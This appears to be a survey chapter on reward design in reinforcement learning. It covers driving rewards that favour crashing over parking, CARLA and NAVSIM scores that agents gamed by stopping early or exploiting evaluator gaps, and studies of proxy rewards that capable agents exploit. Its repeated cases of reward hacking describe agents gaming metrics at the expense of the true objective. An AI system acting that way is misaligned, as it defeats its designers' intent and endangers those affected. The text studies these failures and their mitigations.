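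The next step is to draw a graph of which measures cause which others, and choose the cheapest set that covers everything the designer cares about. A measure is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. Suppose passenger comfort depends only on jolting and noise. If a passenger survey costs 10 and sensors for jolting and noise cost 2 and 3, the two sensors are the cheapest choice. Shi and Knox prove that a standard network-flow algorithm can find the cheapest set efficiently.

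In Hungry Thirsty, being fed depends on thirst, location and the decision to eat, so measures of those three could replace a measure of being fed. But rewarding each one separately in a weighted sum could repeat the experts' mistake, because an agent at the water would still collect the reward for not being thirsty.

Shi and Knox then set the weights by asking a person to choose between pairs of invented outcomes. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights. Suppose a trip has two measures, minutes saved and pounds saved, with weights w₁ and w₂ that are not negative and add up to 1. At first w₁ could be anything from 0 to 1. The computer asks whether the person would rather save 10 minutes or £10. Choosing the 10 minutes means that

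10w₁ ≥ 10w₂

so w₁ is at least 0.5, and half of the possible weights are gone. The middle of the remaining range is 0.75, where a minute is worth £3, so the next question offers 10 minutes or £30. If the person now takes the money, w₁ is between 0.5 and 0.75, and a minute is worth between £1 and £3. Ten questions would narrow w₁ to a range of about 0.001.

With more measures, the possible weights form a many-sided region instead of a line, and each question cuts the remaining region through a central point. The number of questions needed grows at most in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of measures and κ is nR/ε, with R the size of the starting region and ε the acceptable error. Greater precision therefore takes relatively few extra questions, since with n fixed, each tenfold reduction in the error adds about the same number.

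Every question leaves some possible weights on both sides, so the answers can never contradict one another and the method can't detect a mistake. If the true w₁ is 0.6 and the person answers the first question wrongly, later answers can only move the estimate towards 0.5. Soft-TAC tolerates mistakes better. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit of a very steep tanh, random errors don't change the best weights if each label is more likely to be right than wrong and some set of weights fits all the correct labels.

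People may also be unable to say which of two runs is better. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that refusing to rank two runs can be rational when objectives such as speed and safety conflict. They add "incomparable" as a possible answer and learn a separate reward for each objective. They also prove that this makes the fitting problem non-convex, so an ordinary search may settle on a poor solution. Shi and Knox's method seems especially likely to ask questions people can't answer, because it deliberately asks about outcomes that score almost equally under the current estimate.

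Shi and Knox prove their result about choosing measures. Their limit on the number of questions comes from established optimisation theory. They report no experiments, so nobody has yet shown that designers can draw the causal graphs, that people answer the invented questions reliably, or that agents trained on the resulting rewards behave better.

### The case for keeping the sum linear

Shi and Knox defend the weighted sum partly because people can interpret it. A designer can read an exchange rate from two weights, which is much harder with a neural network that turns a run into a score. They also cite Ng and Russell's argument that linear rewards keep the computation manageable and are usually sufficient, because any nonlinearity can be built into the measures. Shi and Knox's method of asking questions depends on linearity too. Each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a flat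 boundary, and with a more complicated formula the remaining weights might not form a single region with a useful centre.

The four-number reward in Hungry Thirsty puts the complication into the measures by counting each combination of hunger and thirst separately. With only one weight for being fed and another for not being thirsty, an agent that was both fed and not thirsty would have to earn the sum of the two. Four separate weights remove that restriction, and the score is still a weighted sum.

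The experts still made mistakes even though they could read the weights. P23's weight of 0.5 is easy to read, but its effect depends on how many steps an agent can spend hungry and not thirsty. To interpret a linear reward, a designer therefore also needs to estimate how many steps each weight will apply for, including under behaviour that nobody intends.

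## Driving: what a collision penalty implies, and scores that multiply

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a reward with a person's ranking of many runs, but two runs can be enough to reveal a serious mistake in a driving reward. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Knox and colleagues assume that anyone with a stake in the car would prefer it to stay parked, so they add up the reward for each run and check whether the parked car scores higher. They applied this preference test to published reward functions for autonomous driving, and most failed.

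### From a penalty to a distance

Suppose an invented reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts c points for a crash. On a 10-kilometre route, the parked car scores 0 and the car that crashes halfway scores 5 − c, so the reward passes the test if c is above 5. This threshold depends on the route's length. On a 1-kilometre route, a penalty of 0.6 is enough to pass, although the car earns 0.6 points by driving 600 metres.

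Knox and colleagues therefore add a third run, in which the car arrives safely. They ask how reliable the car has to be before driving scores as well as staying parked. If p is the probability of arriving safely and G is the total reward for a run, the two options tie when

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

The value of p that solves this equation is the indifference point. A car at that point completes p/(1 − p) trips for each trip that ends in a crash, and the crash itself comes after another half trip. On a route of L kilometres, the distance per crash is therefore

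(p/(1 − p) + 1/2) × L

For the invented reward, G is 0 for the parked car, L for the car that arrives and L/2 − c for the car that crashes. The calculation is then:

0 = pL + (1 − p)(L/2 − c)

p/(1 − p) = c/L − 1/2

distance per crash = (c/L − 1/2 + 1/2) × L = c

The length of the route cancels out, and the tolerated distance per crash is exactly c kilometres. A car that drives c kilometres and then crashes gains c points and then loses them all, which leaves it with the same score as the parked car.

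With a reward of 1 per kilometre, a collision penalty of 20 makes driving worthwhile even for a car that crashes every 20 kilometres. To make driving worthwhile only for cars that crash at most once per million kilometres, the designer has to set the penalty, c, to 1,000,000.

The distance is a minimum, and training may well produce a safer car. But the same trade-off applies to every decision on the road. With c at 20, one more kilometre of progress offsets a 5 per cent chance of a crash.

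Other terms in the reward can lower the safety standard. Suppose the designer keeps the crash penalty c at 20 on a 10-kilometre route but also subtracts 10 points when the car runs out of time. A parked car now scores −10, compared with 10 for arriving and −15 for crashing halfway. Driving therefore matches parking on average when the chance of arriving is only 0.2, and the tolerated distance per crash falls from 20 kilometres to 7.5.

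### What the published rewards implied

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers, including every one they found on reinforcement learning for driving at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten in detail, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them. One of the ten described a task in which collisions seem impossible, so they tested the rewards from the other nine. The table shows the totals they estimated. Each reward has its own scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

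| Task | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives | Tolerated distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 km |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | fails the first test |
| City driving, original CARLA reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | fails |
| City driving with turn commands | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | fails |
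| City driving with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 | fails |
| City driving at a set target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | fails |
| Overtaking on a highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 | fails |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | fails |

(The paper prints −515.71 for the crash among pedestrians, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The corrected total of −2,342 gives the published distance of 1.02 kilometres.)

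Seven of the nine rewards score the crash above staying parked. The racing game is a special case, since nobody expects it to meet real safety standards. In most of the others, the crash penalty is tiny compared with the reward for moving. The roundabout reward subtracts 10 points for a collision, but a car at the assumed speed gains about 5 points every tenth of a second. The original CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre and subtracts just over 2 points for a crash that also takes the car fully out of its lane, which is about what the car gains by driving two metres.

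Even the two rewards that pass the preference test allow frequent crashes. Knox and colleagues compared all nine rewards with a rough estimate of the crash rate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest reward, which is for driving among pedestrians, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would still score higher by driving than by staying parked.

These totals depend on estimated speeds and route lengths, and they ignore discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same qualitative result, and the gaps in most rows are wide enough to support this.

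The review also found that 13 of the 19 papers clearly added rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from someone behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, and none of those eight separated the added rewards from the true objective or discussed whether they were safe, as potential-based shaping would be.

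Eight research teams described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had started with a weighted sum and adjusted the weights or the measures by trial and error until the agent learned to drive acceptably. Trial and error may help explain the low penalties. A designer who watches agents in training will notice when a heavy penalty stops them from learning, but the risk that a light penalty implies is much harder to see.

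### The car that will not move

With a penalty of 1,000,000 per collision, the car may never learn to drive. Under the invented reward with a penalty of c, a car that crashes every d kilometres earns an average of 1 − c/d points per kilometre. A beginner that crashes every 500 metres would lose about two million points per kilometre, so it would learn to stay parked and never get the practice it needs. For such a car, driving would score higher than staying parked only if the penalty were below 0.5.

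Knox and colleagues agree that this can happen, but they don't think it justifies a low penalty in the true reward. The penalty that works in training depends on how well the car currently drives, but the definition of good driving should not. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a low penalty that rises to its true value as the car improves. With the invented reward, the penalty might be 0.4 while the car crashes every 500 metres and 80 once it can drive 100 kilometres between crashes.

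They proposed this schedule without testing it. If the car never became safe enough to earn a positive score at the full penalty, it would end up parked, which would be the right result if the designer meant the penalty seriously.

They also suggest expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If each kilometre driven brought a net benefit of $1 (an invented figure), the same arithmetic would put the break-even point at one death every 11.6 million kilometres. People could then debate the dollar value of a life and the distance it implies together.

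Even without crashes, points per kilometre can also rate two services equally when passengers would prefer one of them. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Both make the same average progress, but most passengers would prefer the service that cancels, because they care about arriving.

### CARLA's driving score

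Driving benchmarks often multiply measures instead of adding them, so that good progress can't simply outweigh dangerous driving. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard. Its driving score for a route is the percentage completed, R, multiplied by an infraction penalty, P, which starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the current formula:

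P = 1/(1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and cⱼ is the coefficient for that type. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* instead multiplied the score by a fixed factor for every infraction. The table compares the two rules.

| Infraction | Old factor | New coefficient | New P after one infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
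| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Suppose a car completes 80 per cent of a route, hits one vehicle and runs two red lights. Under the new rule, its penalty is 1/(1 + 0.7 + 0.8), or 0.4, so it scores 32. Under the old rule, the penalty would be 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.294, for a score of 23.5. The two rules give nearly the same score for a single infraction but diverge as infractions accumulate. Ten red lights leave 20 per cent of the score under the new rule and less than 3 per cent under the old one.

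A multiplied score still fails the preference test. A parked car scores 0 because it completes none of the route, while a car that drives halfway, hits a pedestrian and stops there scores 25. Since the score can't fall below zero, no choice of coefficients would put the parked car ahead. This matters less for ranking cars that all attempt the route than it would for deciding whether a car should be on the road.

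### Why it paid to stop early

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, found that the old rule rewarded cars for giving up. Each infraction reduced the credit for the whole route, including the distance the car had already covered. Suppose that infractions multiply a car's score by a factor I per kilometre on average. After a fraction x of a route of L kilometres, the expected score is roughly

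100 × x × I^(xL)

The first part of this formula rises steadily with distance while the last part shrinks exponentially, so the score peaks after −1/ln(I) kilometres, however long the route is. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I at 0.43 for their system, TransFuser++, which learns by imitating a rule-based driver. This puts the peak at 1.18 kilometres. On a route of 10.3 kilometres, the formula gives a score of 4.2 for stopping there and 0.02 for driving to the end.

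Completing the full route is the best choice only if I is above 0.907. To meet that threshold, a car whose only infractions were collisions with vehicles would have to travel about 5.3 kilometres between collisions. A car that drove worse than this would get a higher score by stopping before the end of the route.

Zimmerlin and colleagues therefore programmed their car to stop after 1.5 kilometres, and it took second place in the main track of the 2024 CARLA Challenge. They also tested it with and without stopping on 20 long routes:

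| Version of TransFuser++ | Route completed | Average penalty P | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all towns, drives on | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Trained on all towns, stops early | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Test town withheld, drives on | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Test town withheld, stops early | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping early raised the score about fivefold in the first pair and more than threefold in the second, though the driving did not improve. The strongest entries all completed about 18 per cent or less of the official test routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that these entries also stopped early, whether or not their designers intended it.

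They proposed replacing P with I, the penalty per kilometre. If infractions occur at a constant rate, the score then rises linearly with distance completed, so stopping early can only lower it. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses this normalised score for CARLA's long validation routes but keeps the official driving score for two benchmarks with shorter routes.

### Whether the new formula removes the incentive

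The CARLA team acknowledged that participants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of trying to finish. In March 2025 it introduced the current formula, without adopting the normalised score, and announced that stopping early would no longer be a valid strategy.

That is true of a car that always stops at the same distance. Suppose a bad driver hits pedestrians at random, once per kilometre on average, and commits no other infractions on a 10-kilometre route. Its average score under the new formula is 8.6 if it always stops after 2 kilometres and 10.0 if it drives to the end, so the last 8 kilometres raise the average by only 1.4 points.

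A car that takes account of its own record can still gain by stopping. If the same driver covers the first 2 kilometres without hitting anyone, it has a score of 20. Driving on to the end would give it an average score of only 12.5, because the new penalty for a later collision also applies to the distance already covered. The incentive to stop is much weaker than before, since this driver gets through the first 2 kilometres without a collision only 14 per cent of the time.

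### Training on a product

The order of the operations matters here. CARLA adds up the distance and then multiplies the total by the penalty. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, multiply at each step and then add up the results. Their reward for one step is

r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Each p is 1, or lower while the car is breaking a rule such as the speed limit. A car that speeds loses part of the progress it makes while speeding but keeps everything it earned before. A collision ends the run, and T subtracts 1 more point. The car therefore gains almost nothing by stopping early to protect past progress.

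Jaeger and colleagues designed this reward after seeing problems with a popular weighted sum from an earlier system called Roach. The Roach reward gives a car points at every step for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Some agents learned to wait through the green light to collect more points during the next red one. Like the boat in the lagoon, they repeated a rewarded event, in this case standing still. The new reward limits progress to 100 points in total, so an agent can't earn more by waiting.

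Changing the reward did not help immediately. The table shows driving scores for agents trained with each reward, using small or large batches of experience per update.

| Reward | Batches of 256 | Batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, weighted sum | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL, multiplied progress | 21 | 38 |

With large batches, the Roach agents ended up not driving on many routes, because a stationary car still earned good rewards for its position and orientation. The CaRL agents improved with large batches, and later reached a score of 64 after training on 30 times as much experience. With small batches, Roach's weighted sum did better than CaRL's reward, so a designer who had tested only small batches would have kept the weighted sum.

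The CaRL reward also fails the preference test. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, and a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small on purpose, so that agents would not learn early in training to avoid driving. They point out that a policy that completes every route without an infraction is the best possible under both their reward and CARLA's score, but that does not settle how the reward ranks imperfect policies. The final agent still had 0.36 collisions with vehicles per kilometre, or about one every 2.8 kilometres, on routes full of staged hazards. Some of these were other cars hitting it from behind, which CARLA counts against the agent.

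### NAVSIM's score

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that uses recordings of real traffic. The driving system sees camera images and other sensor data from one moment and plans the next four seconds. A simulator then carries out the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The original score for each scene, still in use in *ReactDrive* (2026), is

NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12

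The first two terms are safety checks. NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. The bracket is a weighted sum of scores for progress (EP), keeping a safe time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C), each between 0 and 1.

A car that makes 80 per cent of the possible progress and passes everything else scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If it also clips a parked object, its score halves to 0.46. If it leaves the road, it scores 0, however much progress it makes.

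A stationary car makes no progress but can pass every other check, so it scores 7/12, or 0.58. A crash into another vehicle scores 0, so NAVSIM's score passes the preference test. But if a successful plan scores 1, the indifference point is p = 7/12, so the score favours driving over standing still even if 41 per cent of the plans end in a crash.

This happens because NAVSIM multiplies within a scene but averages across scenes. Suppose one system scores 0.90 in every scene, and another scores 0.95 in 98 per cent of scenes but crashes in the rest, scoring zero there. The second system has the higher average, 0.931 against 0.900, because slightly faster progress in the other scenes more than makes up for the crashes.

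The checks seem to matter more than the weights. Giving progress, time to collision and comfort equal weights would have left the top three places in the 2024 NAVSIM challenge unchanged. The weight on comfort has little effect because systems hardly differ in comfort. In a later study of many driving systems, only 0.14 per cent of plans failed on comfort.

The second version, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe, adds checks for driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC). It also adds lane keeping (LK) and splits comfort into two parts, HC and EC:

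NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC)/16

EC compares consecutive plans, so a car loses points if its plan keeps changing. If the human driver broke the same rule in the recorded scene, the car isn't penalized for the violation, because the driver may have had a good reason, such as getting around an obstacle. NAVSIM's developers later corrected this filter. *Vault* (2026) lists results from the old and new evaluators separately and doesn't compare them.

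The new version also tests whether a car can recover from its own errors. After scoring the first plan, it scores new plans from artificial scenes that start near where the first plan ended. Closer scenes count more, with a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²) at a distance of d metres. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the current value of σ² as 0.1. The final score is the first score multiplied by the weighted average of the later ones.

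Suppose the car from the earlier example fails the lane-keeping check but passes the rest. Its first score is (4 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2)/16, or 0.81. Two follow-up scenes start 0.2 and 0.5 metres from the end of its plan, which gives them weights of 0.74 and 0.26. If the car scores 0.9 and 0.5 in these scenes, its weighted average is 0.80, and multiplying this by the first score gives a final score of 0.65. The official evaluator also scores the preceding moment in the recording and averages the two results.

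Cao and colleagues compared this procedure with full simulation, in which the car keeps receiving new information as it drives. Across 83 driving systems, a reduced version of the new score accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the full simulation's scores, while a single stage accounted for 70 per cent.

### Training systems to raise the score

Researchers now use NAVSIM's score as a training reward as well as a test. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affected the driving. To test the original score, which leaves out driving direction, the researchers took plans that followed the route and shifted them sideways into the wrong lane at the same speed. In 42 matched pairs, the shifted cars drove an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, and the average score changed by 0.00002.

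They then compared systems trained only to imitate human drivers with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the original score. The table shows each measure before and after reinforcement learning. Jitter is how much the planned heading wavers, so lower is better.

| System | Original score | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
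| ReCogDrive, large | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

All four systems' scores rose, but both ReCogDrive systems became worse at the three things the score did not measure. Qwen-Drive changed in the same direction, though its drop on the driving-direction measure was too small to be clear. NoRD improved on everything. It started from a much lower score, and it can choose only from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may have kept its plans realistic. Systems aren't penalised for bad behaviour that the score leaves out, but they don't necessarily learn it.

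The benchmark's second version detected much of this. In its two-stage test, the scores of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive did not clearly change after reinforcement learning, while NoRD's rose from 0.178 to 0.257. The other three systems stayed on the road more often and made more progress, but their consecutive plans were much less consistent.

Adding measures did not fix another problem, which comes from how the simulator carries out a plan. NAVSIM uses a controller that steers a simulated car along the planned path and smooths out some of its irregularities. Zhu and colleagues ran the systems in a different simulator, WorldEngine, where the systems replanned every half second. They tested them with a similar controller and then with direct playback, which moves the car exactly as planned. Reinforcement learning raised the small ReCogDrive system's score from 0.580 to 0.798 with the controller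 but lowered it from 0.688 to 0.452 with playback. The large ReCogDrive system and Qwen-Drive showed the same reversal, while NoRD improved with both methods.

After reinforcement learning, Qwen-Drive left the road in 111 of 288 scenes with playback, up from 26 before. When the researchers held its first plan fixed, switching to playback hardly changed its score, which suggests that replanning caused the problem. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83 per cent of its plans would have slowed the car shortly afterwards, but the next plan usually set a higher speed instead.

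## Traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators: wrong weights and wrong measures

The driving studies found flaws in rewards that people had written for other purposes. To learn which kinds of mistake do the most harm, researchers need to state the true objective, put a known error into the reward, and watch what happens as agents become more capable. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) did this with nine flawed rewards in four simulators.

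### Three kinds of error

In the traffic simulator, the agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. All of them drive either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In the COVID simulator, the agent raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing each day, and it sees test results instead of the true number of infections. In Riverraid, an Atari game, it flies a plane along a river. In the glucose simulator, it doses insulin every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes.

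For each case, Pan and colleagues wrote down a true reward and a flawed substitute, called a proxy. They trained agents only on the proxy and then scored them on the true reward. They varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of the neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

They sorted the errors into three types. A misweighting uses the right measures but gives them the wrong relative weights, for example by penalising hard acceleration too lightly. An ontological error uses the wrong measure for the right concept, such as average speed to represent commute time. A scope error measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

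| Simulator | Type of error | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | weight | acceleration penalised too lightly | no | no |
| Traffic | weight | lane changes penalised too lightly | yes | yes |
| Traffic | measure | average speed replaces commute time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | scope | speed monitored only near the merge | yes | yes |
| COVID | weight | health cost penalised too lightly | no | no |
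| COVID | measure | political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | weight | jerky movement penalised too lightly | no | no |
| Riverraid | measure | penalty for shooting added | no | no |
| Glucose | measure | health risk replaces cost of treatment | yes | no |

### The car that stays on the ramp

Average speed can be a misleading substitute for commute time, even though faster traffic usually gets people home sooner. In the merging task, agents with small networks joined the highway and slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks avoided this by stopping the car on the ramp.

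Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, all with 1,200 metres to go. If the ramp car merges, it drives at 15 metres per second and the others at 20. If it waits, the others drive at 24. The table uses these invented numbers and averages the speeds over the first 50 seconds, while all ten cars are still on the road.

| Ramp car | Average speed | Average commute |
|---|---|---|
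| Merges at once | 19.5 m/s | 62 seconds |
| Waits ten minutes, then merges | 21.6 m/s | 113 seconds |

Waiting 50 seconds for the nine cars to pass would have improved both measures, with an average commute of 58 seconds. With longer waits the measures diverge, because a stationary car lowers the average speed by the same amount at every moment while its own commute keeps growing. Any wait longer than 90 seconds makes the average commute worse than merging at once. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reran this task in *Correlated Proxies* and note that the stopped car also blocks everyone behind it on the ramp.

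### Leaving out political cost

In the COVID case, the proxy measured infections and the severity of restrictions. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy scored very well on the proxy, but the true reward also penalized political unpopularity, and strict rules are unpopular when the public sees few signs of illness.

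*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a version of this task that gives infections a weight of 10, the level of restrictions 0.1 and abrupt changes 0.01. The true reward adds political cost, also with a weight of 10. The next table applies these weights to two invented policies, leaving out abrupt changes.

| Policy | Infections | Restrictions | Political cost | Proxy | True reward |
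|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts late | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | −5.2 | −6.2 |
| Acts early | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −2.15 | −8.15 |

Acting early wins under the proxy but loses under the true reward. It would also win if the designer had included political cost with any weight below 6.1. Leaving out a measure is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so wrong measures and wrong weights are less distinct than the three types suggest.

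In the glucose simulator, agents with larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the true objective to be the expected cost to a patient who can't easily afford treatment. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, cutting the chance of a visit by one percentage point saves enough to buy only about 42 extra units. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with health as the true objective and cost as the proxy. Many people would not call the first experiment's result a failure, because the patient was healthier, though at a higher cost.

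### How much nine cases can show

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases: one of the four misweightings, three of the four wrong measures, and the only scope error. These are too few cases to show that wrong measures are more dangerous than wrong weights. If four failures fell at random among the eight cases of those two types, a split at least as uneven as three to one would happen almost half the time. Pan and colleagues also built the cases by hand, and the harm from a wrong weight depends on how wrong it is.

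Two of the "no" entries need qualifying too. The Riverraid misweighting did no harm as the networks grew, but when the researchers trained agents on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. In the other Riverraid case, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents that flew better survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards went up. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running.

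Pan and colleagues also tested kinds of capability other than network size. When they let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, had a similar but slight effect.

The study is convincing evidence that a more capable agent can do worse on the true objective, but it doesn't show how often this happens. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examined this question using randomly generated rewards in small artificial environments. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell as the agent optimised the proxy harder. Random rewards avoid the bias of hand-picked examples, but they don't resemble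 the rewards that designers write.

### Why a wrong weight can seem harmless at first

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall geometrically, using the convex region of action frequencies from the proof about coin tosses in Deep Sea Treasure. Training moves the policy through this region in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too, until the policy reaches a side of the region. Training then has to continue along that side, and this may lower the true reward.

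A simpler example with two measures, x and y, works the same way. A unit of x takes one minute, a unit of y takes two, and a run lasts 12 minutes. The designer values x + 3y but uses the proxy x + y.

| Stage of the search | x | y | Proxy | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No time left to waste | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Trading y for x | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| Best under the proxy | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

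At first the agent wastes most of its time, so it can improve on both measures at once, and wrong weights do little harm. Once it uses every minute, it can gain x only by giving up y, and the weights determine how much y it will give up for a given gain in x. A designer who tests the weights on a weak agent may therefore not notice that they are wrong.

This gives a gradual decline, but four of Pan and colleagues' five failures came suddenly. They call these phase transitions, because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour at a certain network size. A rare loophole could have this effect. If one candidate behaviour in 1,000 exploits a loophole and outscores all the rest, a search that tries 10 candidates at random will find it about 1 per cent of the time, one that tries 1,000 will find it 63 per cent of the time, and one that tries 10,000 will almost always find it. Neural networks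 don't learn by trying behaviours at random, so this is only a rough picture, but it suggests why results from weaker agents gave little warning.

### Why correlation did not protect the true reward

Pan and colleagues tested whether these failures arose because the proxies were poor to begin with. They ran trained agents 30 times and compared the two rewards across the runs. The correlation was lower than early in training, but it was still strongly positive in most of the cases they tested. Only the merging task with average speed had a negative correlation. The correlation had some value as a warning, since some of the most highly correlated pairs showed no failure and the negatively correlated pair showed the worst.

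But a correlation across runs of one policy mostly reflects luck, such as how heavy the traffic was that day. It doesn't show what happens when training replaces that policy with another. Here are three invented runs for each of two policies:

| Policy | Proxy in each run | True reward in each run | Average proxy | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 7 | 2 | 6 |
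| Blocks the ramp | 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 3 |

Within each policy the correlation is a perfect 1, yet the policy with the higher proxy has the lower true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues build this problem into their definition of reward hacking. A proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that some base policy encounters, such as ordinary human driving. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy's. This test is stricter than checking whether the true reward has fallen from its peak. If the base policy did nothing, the agent in the example with x and y would not count as hacking, because it still finishes 12 points ahead of that policy.

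### When a proxy stays safe to optimise

If the trouble comes from unfamiliar situations, one remedy is to keep the agent near familiar ones. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on how much the true reward must improve, and Liu and colleagues derived this tighter version:

true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²)

Here r is the correlation under the base policy, and g is the gain in the proxy. Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. It is calculated by dividing how often the new policy visits each combination of situation and action by how often the base policy does, averaging this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtracting 1.

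Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If D is 5, the true reward must rise by at least 1.6 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If D is 20, the lower bound is 1.6 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.8, so the true reward may have fallen even though the correlation and the proxy gain are the same. If the agent goes somewhere the base policy never goes, there is no guarantee.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for this kind of difference during training. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better. Four versions of the penalty compare which situations the policies reach, and the third row gives the best of these.

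| Training | Traffic | COVID | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 |
| Proxy alone | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 |
| Proxy with penalty | −1,150 | −10.24 | −47,600 |
| True reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 |

With the penalty, agents achieved about 85 per cent of the possible improvement over the base policy in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 21 per cent in the COVID task. The lower COVID result makes sense because the proxy left out political cost. The penalty can limit that cost by keeping the agent close to past policy, but it doesn't reward the agent for reducing it.

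Penalising differences in the agent's actions, as is common in language-model training, worked less well for glucose. Slightly reducing each insulin dose changes the actions only a little, but over many doses it leads to very different glucose levels.

These results are somewhat optimistic, since the researchers chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward. Liu and colleagues avoid this by training the agent against the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation. This gave better worst-case results, but the designer still has to choose the correlation, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

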